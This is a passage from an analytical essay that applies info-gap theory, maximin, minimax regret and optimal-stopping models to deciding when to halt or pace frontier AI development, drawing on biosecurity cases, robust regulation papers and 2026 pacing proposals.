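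The loss from halting is certain only because the table assumes that everyone joins. Suppose instead that a rival might overtake whoever halts, in which case the loss is 95 for halting and 50 for waiting, as before. The best estimate of the probability that a rival overtakes is zero, but this estimate and the one for a fast takeoff could each be too low by up to α, with a false alarm correspondingly less likely. For errors of up to 30 percentage points, the highest expected loss is now 12.2 + 126α for waiting and 20 + 75α for halting.

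With a loss limit of 25, waiting tolerates an error of 10.2 points and halting only 6.7, so the recommendation changes from halting to waiting. Halting is more robust only if the limit is above about 31.5, where the lines now cross. Here, unlike under maximin, the rival affects the decision in proportion to how likely it might be.

The result also depends on how fast the sets grow for each estimate. Technion's *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), a set of lecture notes on choices between lotteries, allows the error in one probability to grow faster than the error in another. If the possible error in the rival's probability grows half as fast as the error in the probability of a fast takeoff, halting tolerates 13.3 points and waiting 12.5, so halting is again the more robust option. The analyst has to decide how much more to trust one estimate than the other, which is close to the judgement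 that people couldn't make in the first place.

### Sick animals and stray geckos

Most applications of info-gap theory to timing an intervention come from biosecurity, where an outbreak may be very expensive and its probability is hard to estimate. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) ask how many animals border officials should test in an imported herd of 250. An undetected infection costs 10 million units, while a positive test leads officials to destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. The cost of testing rises steeply, from nothing for one animal to 81,000 for ten. The chance that any given animal is infected is uncertain, and the sets of values considered extend upwards from zero.

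| Highest acceptable expected loss (millions) | Most robust number of tests | Infection rate tolerated, per animal | Chance that the herd has an infected animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.021% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.043% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.091% | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.148% | 31% |
| 4 | 13 | 0.216% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the infection rate, and the paper assumes that animals catch the disease independently. As in the decision about a halt, people who accept a higher expected loss take more precautions. Testing costs money even if the herd is healthy and pays off only if the disease is fairly common, so a tight limit on expected loss allows little testing.

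Another example is Barrow Island, a nature reserve off Western Australia that also has a gas plant. The government required a surveillance programme with at least an 80% chance of detecting an invasive species. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory*, studied how large a population of Asian house geckos the programme should be designed to detect. Experts had suggested a population of eight. Surveillance for that size would cost 11,143 Australian dollars if the best estimates of 40 uncertain quantities, such as how easily each method finds a gecko, were correct.

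That prediction has a robustness of zero, because any error in the expensive direction would push the cost above it. A budget of 40,000 dollars would be enough even if every estimate were wrong by up to 37.5%. If the programme only had to detect a population of 20, a budget of 38,572 dollars would be enough even with errors of 50%. Looking for larger populations is therefore more robust on this measure, but it means finding the geckos later. Liu and colleagues warn against going too far, because 20 geckos are harder to eradicate than eight and do more damage. The requirement covered only the cost of surveillance, so the calculation left out the main reason for early detection. Waiting would likewise score as very robust for a government that set a limit only on the economic cost of its AI policy.

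*Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same island, puts the limit on the cost of eradication instead. In one scenario, the predicted cost is 41 million dollars, but the plan needs a budget of 410 million to tolerate errors of just 10%. Once errors exceed about 60%, increasing the budget doesn't help. More surveillance now makes the plan more robust, and so does keeping geckos out. With a budget of 500 million dollars, the plan tolerates errors of 12% if about 50 geckos arrive each year and 51% if only one does.

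So people can sometimes make a plan more robust without improving their estimates. In the three-state table, suppose that preparing for a halt made a late one more effective, and lowered the loss from waiting in a fast takeoff from 80 to 50. The estimates could then be off by 12.1 points, instead of 3.6, before waiting exceeded the limit of 15. Preparing this way is probably easier than estimating the probability of a takeoff to within a few points.

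Some research also addresses when to stop intervening. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* concerns how many surveys in a row must find nothing before managers declare a species gone. Governments would face a similar question about lifting a pause, since a quiet period could mean that the danger had passed or that it remained undetected.

### Is it maximin under another name?

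The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has long criticized info-gap theory, and Sniedovich (2022) dates his two main objections to a 2006 report. One is that the theory is less new than its supporters say. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* argues that the theory's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin. To see why, suppose a planner chooses both an option and an error α, and an opponent then picks any probability in U(α). The planner scores α if the option still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Info-gap theory recommends exactly the choice with the best guaranteed score.

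Ben-Haim replies that the two methods can give different advice from the same information. Suppose a government thinks its estimate of 10% could be wrong by up to 15 percentage points. The highest expected loss is then 23.9 for waiting and 20 for halting, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maximin recommends halting. But if the government requires a loss of 15 or less, info-gap theory recommends waiting, because only waiting could meet that requirement.

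He concedes that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as maximin by assuming the person believes the error falls within a suitable range. The government above behaves like a maximin reasoner who thinks the error is below 10 points. But it doesn't believe that, and it shouldn't change its beliefs to make the worst case look acceptable.

Troffaes and Gosling work out when the disagreement makes no practical difference. Each α has a lowest worst-case expected loss that any option can achieve. If that loss equals the requirement at some α, and would rise if α grew any further, info-gap theory selects the same options as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does at that α. In the three-state table, this holds for any requirement from 12.2 up to, but not including, 20.

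When these conditions fail, either method can do worse than the other. With an error of exactly 10 points, halting and waiting both have a worst expected loss of 20, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule ranks them equally. Info-gap theory with a limit of 20 ranks halting higher because it would still be acceptable if the error were larger, and Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would probably agree. Info-gap theory can do worse if losses jump at some size of error, as they might at a point of no return. Two options may then become unacceptable at the same size of error and count as equally robust, although one always has a lower loss. Troffaes and Gosling favor the maximin rule in that case.

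Sniedovich's first objection therefore seems right about the mathematics, but it does little to weaken the method. A planner who knows what a plan must achieve, but not how wrong the estimates could be, can still use info-gap theory, and learning that Wald had the idea first would not help that planner much.

### Searching around a doubtful estimate

The other objection is more serious. Sniedovich argues that info-gap robustness is the same as the radius of stability, a measure that *Risk Analysis 101* dates to about 1960. The radius of stability is the distance from a system's normal state to the nearest point where it stops working. It suits small disturbances around a value that people know well. But under deep uncertainty, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and the truth may lie far from it, outside the range the calculation covers.

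Ben-Haim answers that the nested sets usually grow without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to the neighbourhood of the estimate. It also doesn't assume that the estimate is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be. In his 2012 paper, Ben-Haim says that Sniedovich's discussion of "voodoo decision making" misses the point. The greater the robustness, the further from the estimate people can have confidence in the decision, but they have to judge how much robustness is enough.

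This answers only part of the objection. The sets may grow without limit, but the calculation stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond it affects the result. An option that failed only in a narrow band close to the estimate would rank below one that failed everywhere a little further out. That misranking can't occur in the three-state example, because the expected loss of waiting rises steadily with the probability of a fast takeoff, so once waiting fails, it fails at every higher probability too.

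The error a plan can tolerate should be compared with how much people disagree about the estimate. Suppose informed people put the probability of a fast takeoff anywhere from 5% to 50%. With a limit of 25, waiting is acceptable only up to 26.4%, so it fails for much of that range. Halting is acceptable across the whole range, whatever the starting estimate. Sniedovich's objection therefore weakens the case for waiting but not the case for halting, as long as everyone joins the halt and a loss of 20 is acceptable.

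If the limit is 15, a government that starts with an estimate of 10% should wait, but its plan fails if the probability exceeds 13.6%. If it starts with 30%, neither option is acceptable, because waiting has an expected loss of 27.8 and halting loses 20. Under info-gap theory, its only choices are then to relax the requirement or find a better plan.

The objection is most damaging when a rival might overtake. With a limit of 25 and errors that grow equally fast, waiting is more robust if the best estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff is below about 16%, and halting is more robust above that. Two ministers with best estimates of 10% and 20% would therefore get opposite advice, as they might from expected-value reasoning, even though the method is meant for people who don't trust their probabilities.

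Starting from a single estimate doesn't always distort the answer. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied info-gap theory, which starts from a single estimate, and robust decision making to greenhouse gas emissions. The climate might change abruptly beyond some threshold, but the threshold was unknown. The two methods led to similar, though not identical, policies.

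An analyst assessing a halt could avoid much of the problem by reporting the point at which each plan fails, rather than that point's distance from a favourite estimate. In the three-state table with a limit of 25, waiting is acceptable if the probability of a fast takeoff is no higher than about 26%. People who put that probability at 5% and people who put it at 50% can both accept this statement, and can see that they would have to settle whether the probability is above 26%.

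## How do the recommended dates change as time passes?

The loss table treats waiting as a single option, but a government that waits for one more round of evidence can decide to wait again once that evidence arrives. Economists call the choice of when to take an irreversible step a stopping problem. *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) studies one that resembles the decision about a halt. Acting later brings a larger reward, but anyone who misses an unknown deadline gets nothing. Examples include a start-up that wants to launch before a competitor does, or authorities deciding when to shut down parts of public life during an outbreak.

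For a halt, the deadline is the moment after which stopping would no longer work, perhaps because a takeoff has gone too far. A later halt is worth more for the same reasons that waiting had the lower loss in a slow takeoff. Let u(t) be the value of a halt after t months and F(t) the probability that the deadline has passed by then. A plan to halt after t months is worth

v(t) = (1 − F(t)) u(t).

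The hazard h(t) is the chance per month that the deadline falls now, given that it hasn't fallen yet. Waiting a little longer adds value at the rate u′(t) but risks losing all of u(t), so at the best date

u′(t) = h(t) u(t).

In other words, the government should wait as long as the percentage gain from another month is greater than the hazard.

Suppose that a halt after t months is worth 1 + t/6, so it is worth 1 today, 2 after six months and 4 after eighteen, and that missing the deadline is worth 0. These values are gains, unlike the figures in the loss table. The hazard of the deadline arriving is 1/12 a month in the short-deadline model and 1/24 in the long-deadline model, so the deadline is on average 12 or 24 months away. Waiting increases the value of a halt at a rate of 1/(6 + t) a month, which is 17% at the start, 8.3% at month 6 and 4.2% at month 18. Waiting is worthwhile until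 this rate falls to the hazard, so the best date is month 6 if the deadline is short and month 18 if it is long.

| Rule, applied once at the start | Month of halt | Value if deadline is short | Value if deadline is long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 6 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| Expected value, 80% chance of short deadline | 7.8 | 1.20 | 1.66 | 0.23 |
| Expected value, 50% chance | 11.3 | 1.12 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
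| Minimax regret | 11.3 | 1.12 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| Expected value, 20% chance | 15.5 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 0.23 |

Every date after the start is worth less under the short-deadline model, so maximin selects the date that is best under that model. A date's regret under a model is how much less it is worth than the best date under the same model. Minimax regret happens to agree with expected value at 50% probability on each model, because the least favourable prior is split almost exactly evenly between the two models.

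None of these rules recommends halting today, not even maximin, which recommended it in the three-state table. At the start, another month of acceleration adds more than either hazard takes away. Maximin would recommend an immediate halt only if the government took seriously a model with a hazard of at least one in six per month.

### Recalculating along the way

If months pass uneventfully and a halt remains possible, a government that recalculates may find that its rule recommends a different date, even though it has learned nothing unexpected. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

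Expected-value reasoning keeps the same date as time passes. Someone who initially gives a short deadline a 50% chance will have lowered that to about 38% by month 11.3, because a short deadline would probably have passed by then. But the original calculation allowed for this change, so they still halt at month 11.3. Maximin also keeps its date in this example, because the short-deadline model remains the worst case for any further wait.

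Minimax regret does not keep its date if the government compares only the dates that are still open.

| Month of recalculation | Date that minimises the largest regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 10.9 |
| 9 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 12.9 |
| 15 | 15.2 |
| 18 | 18 |

When the government reaches month 11.3, the best date under the short deadline has already passed, so halting at once has no regret under that model. Under the long deadline, halting at once is worth 2.88, while waiting until month 18 is worth 3.03 on average, so halting at once has a regret of 0.14. A short delay reduces this regret and adds only a little under the short deadline. Waiting another 1.2 months minimizes the largest regret, at 0.09. After those 1.2 months, the same calculation gives another delay, and this repeats until month 18.

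The recommended date moves slightly earlier during the first six months because a mistake under the short deadline matters more once the government has survived the early risk. After that, it only moves later. A government that keeps recalculating ends up with a policy of halting at month 18, whose largest regret, measured from the start, is 0.32 instead of 0.09. If the deadline is short, there is only a 22% chance that a halt will still be possible by then, and the policy is worth 0.89, less than halting on the first day.

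### Regret over options that have gone

One remedy may be to keep comparing the remaining options with those that are no longer available. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show how this can prevent procrastination. In their example, a student has an exam in two days, which may be easy or hard. Suppose, consistent with their conditions, that studying on both days is worth 0 if the exam is easy and 5 if it is hard. Playing today and studying tomorrow is worth 2 either way, and playing on both days is worth 4 if the exam is easy and 1 if it is hard.

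On the first day, the largest regret is 3 for playing and then studying, and 4 for each alternative. The student therefore plays and plans to study on the second day. By then it is too late to study on both days. If the student drops that option from the comparison, the largest regret is 2 for studying and 1 for playing, so the student plays again. If the student keeps it, the largest regret is 3 for studying and 4 for playing, so the student studies as planned.

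Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, gives a similar example about an investor. Selling a stock today brings a gain of 0. If the investor holds it, the price will rise by 5 or fall by 7, then move again before the investor has to sell. Minimax regret recommends holding the stock at first and selling it if the price falls. But after a fall, the investor can either sell at a loss of 7 or hold on for a final gain of 4 or loss of 16. The largest regret is now 11 for selling and 9 for holding, so the investor holds. If the investor also compared these options with the forgone sale at 0, the largest regret for holding would rise to 16, and the investor would sell as originally planned.

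This remedy doesn't work in the halt example. The investor could have done better by selling before the price fell, but a halt gains value for as long as it remains possible. If a halt is still possible at month 11.3, halting then is worth more than halting at month 6 would have been. Past dates are never the best in hindsight, so including them changes none of the regrets.

Keeping forgone options in the comparison is necessary to rule out reversals in general, but it isn't sufficient. Halpern and Leung prove that it prevents reversals when the decision-maker learns nothing along the way, but a government that can still halt has learned that the deadline hasn't passed. They also describe a student who plans to study, finds out overnight whether the exam is hard, and then abandons the plan either way, even with forgone options included.

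Giving less weight to models that fit the evidence badly doesn't solve the problem either. Weighted minimax regret allows this, and in a method that Halpern and Leung call likelihood updating, each model's weight depends on how well it predicted what happened. If both models start with full weight, likelihood updating keeps the recommended date at month 11.3 for the first six months. But the weight of the short-deadline model keeps falling, so the later delays are longer. At month 11.3, the recommended date is month 12.9, compared with 12.5 without the weights.

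The conflict is general. Hayashi proves that a person whose choices are fully consistent over time cannot let options they don't choose affect how they rank the others. Minimax regret violates this condition, as the sprint example showed. The proof assumes that people consider only the options still open to them. Someone who also considers past options can avoid the conflict in some problems, as the student and the investor do.

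Whether the recommended date changes also depends on what counts as hindsight. In Hayashi's models, people compare their result with the best they could have done had they known everything in advance. For a halt, the comparison is with someone who knew exactly when the deadline would come and halted just before it. That person would get 3 on average under the short-deadline model and 5 under the long one. The largest expected regret then always comes from the long-deadline model, so minimax regret recommends month 18 throughout.

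With this stricter benchmark, adding a model with an even longer deadline would postpone the halt, and adding one with a shorter deadline would change nothing. The opposite is true under maximin. *Stopping with anticipated regret* (Hayashi, 2009) found a similar pattern: a person who minimises regret can continue a gamble for longer when the probabilities are more uncertain, whereas aversion to ambiguity has the opposite effect. A government could make its minimax-regret policy consistent by adopting the stricter benchmark, but it would have to accept the latest of the dates considered so far.

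### When maximin changes its date

Maximin keeps its date in the main example because one model has the higher hazard throughout, which Auster and Kellner show is the important condition. If the models assign the same value to acting and differ only on the deadline, a maximin planner acts as soon as acting is optimal under any one model, even if waiting is optimal under all the others. If one model always has the highest hazard, this is also the best plan from the start. If no model does, then for some values of acting the planner will act earlier than planned.

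Suppose two experts disagree about when the danger will come. One thinks the hazard is 1/12 a month for the first six months and 1/24 after that, while the other thinks it is 1/24 first and 1/12 later. At the start, the maximin date is month 12, when both experts give a halt the same chance of still being possible. The planned date then moves a month earlier every month. At month 3, the plan is to halt at month 9, and at month 6 the government halts at once. By then the early danger that worried the first expert is over, so only the second expert's forecast of danger ahead still counts.

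The government in this example halts too early by its own original standard. Halting at month 12 would have guaranteed a value of 1.42 whichever expert was right, but a policy of halting at month 6 guarantees only 1.21.

Auster and Kellner also find that pessimism can have the opposite effect when the models disagree about what acting is worth. In the example with constant hazards of 1/12 and 1/24, suppose that a halt on any date would be worth 10% less if the long-deadline model is right, perhaps because rivals would have longer to find ways round it. The long-deadline model is then the worst case both for halting now and for a short delay, and under that model the short delay is worthwhile. The short-deadline model is the worst case only for longer waits.

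At the start, the maximin date is still month 6. When the government reaches month 6, it prefers month 8.5, and at month 8.5 it prefers month 11. The halt stays about two and a half months away until the government approaches month 18, when it acts. A difference of 0.1% instead of 10% would also postpone the halt to month 18, as long as the government never foresaw its own delays.

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, reached a related conclusion about firms deciding when to invest or leave a market. Ambiguity can speed up the decision or delay it, depending on whether continuing or stopping has more ambiguous results. For AI, a maximin government leans towards halting early if people are mainly unsure how much time is left. If they are also unsure whether a halt would do much good, the government may keep putting it off.

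### Acting early to prevent procrastination

A government that foresees these delays can work backwards from month 18. With a difference of 10%, month 15.3 is the last earlier moment when halting at once is as good as waiting until month 18, so a government that had not yet halted would halt then. Month 12.1 is the last moment when halting at once is as good as waiting until month 15.3. Before then, waiting is always better, so the government halts at month 12.1.

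At month 12.1, the decision maker would prefer to halt at month 14.6 if it could commit to that date. But it knows that at month 14.6 it would postpone the halt until month 15.3, and it would rather halt now than wait that long, so it halts at month 12.1. Auster and Kellner call this preemptive stopping.

The date at which a government with foresight halts varies erratically with the size of the disagreement about what a halt is worth. If the difference is 1%, the government halts at month 7.3. At 5% it halts at month 10.2, and at 25% at month 8.5. At 30%, acting early is never better than waiting for month 18, so even a government with perfect foresight waits until then. Auster and Kellner prove that as the difference shrinks to zero, the date approaches the earliest one that any model recommends, which is month 6 here. Their simpler theory, in which only the deadline is uncertain, is therefore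 a good approximation for planners with foresight but a poor one for planners without it.

The results above assume that the government never discards a model, however long it goes without the deadline arriving. Auster and Kellner also consider planners who discard a model once it makes the record so far much less likely than the best-fitting model does. Suppose the government discards a model when the probability it assigns to the record falls below 80% of the best-fitting model's. If the value of a halt is the same under every model, the government discards the short-deadline model after 5.4 months, just before it would have halted, and then waits until month 18. With a threshold of 50%, it would still have the short-deadline model at month 6 and would halt then.

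This resembles the common argument that earlier warnings about AI have not come true and so deserve less attention. The expected-value calculation shows that some updating is right, but surviving five months is weak evidence against a hazard of 1/12. If a government with the 80% threshold foresaw that it would stop taking the short deadline seriously, it would halt before then, at month 5.4. A stricter threshold never makes a planner without foresight act earlier, but it can do so for a planner with foresight.

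### Searching for proof

In the halt example, the only new information is that the deadline hasn't passed. Governments will usually be looking for evidence as well. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies a maximin decision-maker who pays for every month of research and can stop at any time to choose between two irreversible actions. For example, a biotech company may be trying to prove that a drug works. If it succeeds, it launches the drug. The longer it goes without proof, the less likely the drug is to work, and eventually the company should give up.

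Suppose the company puts the chance that the drug works somewhere between 10% and 50%. If the drug works, each month of research has a 50% chance of proving it. The company should give up once the chance that the drug works falls to 5%, which takes about one month without success from 10% and just over four from 50%. With suitable payoffs, the worst case at first is the lower estimate, under which the research is probably wasted, so the company plans to give up after a month. When the month is over, the worst case is the higher estimate, because the company now worries more about abandoning a drug that works, and that estimate calls for three more months.

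A company that foresees this may stop before the worst case changes. Auster and colleagues find that if the range of probabilities is wide enough, the company's best policy is to stop at random, with some chance of stopping in each short period. This protects it against both endless research and giving up on a drug that works. The decision looks hasty to an outsider because it typically comes well before someone with a single probability would stop. A wider range strengthens both tendencies, so stopping times become more spread out.

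A government might let AI development continue while researchers try to prove that a safety method works, planning to halt development if they fail. If it follows maximin, it may keep giving them more time even after the evidence suggests that the method doesn't work, because it fears halting just before they succeed. Or it may foresee that it would keep delaying the halt, and so halt suddenly, with no new evidence to explain the decision. Either course would be hard to defend in public.

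Waiting for a breakthrough doesn't always lead to long delays. Auster and Kellner examine an investor who knows the cost of continuing to fund a start-up but not how soon the start-up will succeed. The worst case is the model with the slowest progress, and the investor gives up as soon as giving up is optimal under any of the models. The biotech company behaves differently because what it gains or loses by giving up depends on whether the drug works.

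### A condition for consistency

Some theorists prevent these reversals by restricting which sets of models a person may use. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel 2007) starts with an example in which the usual method of solving stopping problems, working backwards from the last date, fails. A process moves up or down twice. The chance of moving up each time is 1/3 under one model and 2/3 under the other. Someone who stops after the first move gets 3 if it was up and 1 if it was down. Someone who waits for both moves gets 6 if they differ and 0 if they match.

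Both models give a 4/9 chance of one move up and one down, so a commitment to wait for both moves is worth 8/3. But for a person who works backwards, the worst case depends on the first move. After a move up, the worst case is that another move up is likely, so they would stop and take 3. After a move down, the worst case is that another move down is likely, but waiting is still worth 2, so they would continue. This plan is worth only 7/3 at the start. Someone offered 2.5 to stop immediately would therefore accept if they worked backwards, but refuse if they could commit to waiting for both moves.

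Riedel's condition is that the set of models must be closed under pasting. If it contains two models, it must also contain every model that follows one of them up to some point and the other from then on. In the example, this adds models in which the chance of moving up on the second move depends on the result of the first. Waiting for both moves is then worth only 2 in the worst case, and the two methods agree that the person should take the 2.5. The condition, also called rectangularity, comes from *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002).

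When the condition holds, working backwards gives the right answer. Riedel also proves that an expected-value reasoner using one particular model from the set would then choose the maximin stopping date. Mazzon and Tankov (2024) obtain a related result for investors deciding when to sell assets that could lose their value in an environmental transition. They assume a smoother aversion to ambiguity than maximin and reduce the problem to a series of standard ones.

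Consistency requires more pessimism. When the two experts disagree about when the danger will come, closing the set under pasting adds a model with a hazard of 1/12 throughout. The maximin date is then month 6 from the outset, so the government never changes its mind. But neither expert believes the added model, and the government gives up the better guarantee that a halt at month 12 offered. In the main example, where the hazards are constant, closing the set does not weaken the guarantee, because the worst case is already a hazard of 1/12 throughout.

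Time-consistent preferences also don't remove every surprising effect of ambiguity. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) studies someone with such preferences who can sample evidence before betting. It shows that more ambiguity makes this person sample for longer, until the ambiguity reaches a level at which they refuse to sample at all.

A similar condition on the models helps keep minimax regret consistent over time only if people still compare their choices with options they have already passed up. If they drop those options, according to Halpern and Leung's account of later work by Hayashi, consistency requires a single probability model at every point after the start, which reduces minimax regret to expected-value reasoning.

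### What commitment achieves

A government could instead commit to a halt date at the start. In the main example, this keeps the largest regret at 0.09 rather than letting it grow to 0.32. When a halt may be worth 10% less under the long deadline, committing to month 6 guarantees a value of 1.21. A government with foresight but no commitment halts at month 12.1 and is guaranteed 1.10, while one with neither is guaranteed only 0.89.

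Foresight can therefore only partly replace commitment, and sometimes it doesn't help at all. When the experts disagree about the timing of the danger, the government knows in advance that it will halt at month 6, but it can't prevent this, because its only option is to halt even sooner, which would be worse. Auster and Kellner find more generally that a planner can keep itself from delaying later by acting first, but can't keep itself from acting too early later.

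However, the first calculation has no more authority than later ones. A government that first applied minimax regret at month 12 would commit itself to month 12.9, for the same reasons that one applying it a year earlier would have committed itself to month 11.3. Successive governments could each replace the previous commitment with one that looked sensible at the time. The argument for keeping the earlier date is that, in these examples, the first government had already allowed for everything that has happened since.

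That argument fails if something unforeseen happens. A fixed date would be a bad commitment if researchers discovered in month 4 that the deadline was much closer than either model allowed, or that a halt would do no good. A government can avoid some of this problem by writing down, before the results arrive, how it commits to respond to each result it can foresee.

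## Which limits on the pace of AI development hold under the least favourable assumptions?

A government could limit the pace of AI development and change the limit as it learns more, instead of committing to a date for a halt. Supporters of this approach, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, call it pacing. Amodei (2026) distinguishes pacing from halting in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would continue to train models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

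How strict the limit should be depends on facts the government doesn't have. Two economic models from 2026 are designed to find limits that hold even if those facts turn out badly. In one, the government doesn't know what an AI company has learned or how much the company cares about harm. In the other, it doesn't know how effective safety research is.

### A firm that knows more and cares less

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a firm whose technology may be beneficial or harmful. People can learn which it is by scaling the technology up, but they can't scale it down again. They can also learn by waiting, but this delays any benefits. Some evidence requires both scaling and waiting, such as a side effect that appears only after a powerful model has been in use for a while.

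The firm sees everything the regulator sees, and perhaps more. It is keener to go ahead, because it bears only part of the harm or gets more than its share of the benefits. The regulator doesn't know what else the firm may learn or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. It can use taxes, subsidies, caps or any combination of them, and it wants the policy with the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the firm's information and interests.

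Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit holds under the least favourable assumptions. The regulator works out how fast it would go if it were developing the technology, using only its own information, and caps the firm at that pace. The firm may go slower, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it receives new evidence.

In a made-up example, AI can be at level 0, 1 or 2 in each of two periods, and it can never return to a lower level. The regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that AI is beneficial. If it is, each period is worth 1 at level 1 and 2 at level 2. If AI is harmful, each period is worth −1 at level 1 and −4 at level 2. Researchers can test whether AI is harmful only once it has reached level 1. The test is right 80% of the time and gives its result before the second period.

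The regulator's own best path is to go to level 1, then to level 2 only if the test result is good. The table shows the average value to society of this speed limit and three other policies when a firm bears a tenth of the harm.

| Policy | Firm knows only what the regulator knows | Firm knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −0.80 | 2.40 |
| Level 1 first, then level 2 whatever the test shows | −0.20 | 1.80 |
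| Level 1 in both periods | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive speed limit | 0.64 | 1.68 |

A firm that knows the truth never develops harmful AI, because a tenth of the harm is enough to deter it. Looser limits therefore do better with such a firm, but badly if the firm is guessing. The adaptive limit has the best guarantee, at 0.64.

No policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know only what the regulator knows, and in that case the regulator can't do better than its own best path.

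The harder part of the proof is to show that society never gets less than 0.64 on average. It gets exactly that if the firm always goes as fast as the cap allows, whatever the firm privately knows. If the firm sometimes goes slower, it must have a reason to hold back even though it bears only part of the harm. That reason is even stronger for society, so going slower can only improve the result.

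### Why the regulator keeps to the limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit avoids the dynamic inconsistency that affects some rules in the previous section. If there are finitely many technology levels, it is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace.

A regulator might want to replace a policy because the firm acted strategically to get an easier rule later, because the firm's choices showed that it isn't the kind of firm the regulator feared, or because the technology has advanced so far that the old rule no longer serves society.

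Other policies can match the speed limit's guarantee at the start. For example, the regulator could set the same cap and also pay the firm to move up towards it. But the regulator would later do better to withdraw the payment, because a firm with bad news would stop sooner without it. Removing every incentive of this kind leaves only the cap.

The result depends on the assumption that the regulator reasons about the worst case only when it considers the firm. It has a single probability that the technology is beneficial, which it updates in the ordinary way. In the example, a regulator who put this probability at 40% instead of 60% would keep AI at level 0, which amounts to a halt. Officials who can't agree on the probability therefore can't agree on the limit either, and if they used the whole range of their estimates, the inconsistencies described in the previous section could return.

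*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an earlier model in which the firm learns only by developing the technology further, not by waiting, and chooses when to stop. The best guarantee comes from an entry fee, no further tax and a hard quota on total development. This resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which firms can test new products within set limits. Below the quota, nothing discourages the firm from stopping when it gets bad news.

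The quota protects society against weak optimism, in which the firm is just hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop. This can easily happen when the harms are rare and extreme. Every step without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, and without a quota the eventual loss to society has no limit. A series of AI models that cause no catastrophe could make their developers more confident in the same way.

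The quota also adapts if the regulator learns, but it restricts only how far development may go. The 2026 speed limit also restricts how soon it may get there, because in that model the passage of time itself provides evidence.

Going slowly can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy if a harmful technology can become beneficial over time. But to calculate the limit, the regulator has to know how quickly the technology becomes beneficial, and nobody knows this for AI.

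### What the pacing proposals promise

The economist Li Gan makes this the central unknown. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests several proposals for pacing, most of them from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four options for the US government:

- A temporary pause in improving the most capable models, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute (chips and the data centres that run them) to serve customers.
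- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- A ban on using AI models for AI research until they are, say, nine months old.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The pause would need the least preparation. The minimum share for safety research is easier to enforce when the research is published, because a company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would be sharing it with its competitors. The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option if governments can implement it well, but admits that the risk assessments would be subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors.

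The proposals also have to limit delay because China could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. A slowdown by the United States alone could therefore last about a year.

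Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) that Anthropic will adopt a 14-day waiting period, which could grow over time.

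Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, and a 14-day period by about four weeks. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

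### How safety research lowers the hazard

Gan models the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed, their shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard per month is

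λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the hazard from operating the current model, k is the hazard from each step to a more capable one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k depend on how capable AI already is. Safety knowledge protects against later models as well as the current one, and each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the hazard.

If S stayed at zero, a steady slowdown would increase the overall risk. The lab would still take the same steps, with the same total hazard, but it would operate each dangerous model for longer. A steady slowdown reduces the risk only if researchers use the extra time to raise S enough.

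In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share of compute adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so if the lab moved all its compute to safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast and add 0.236 to S each month.

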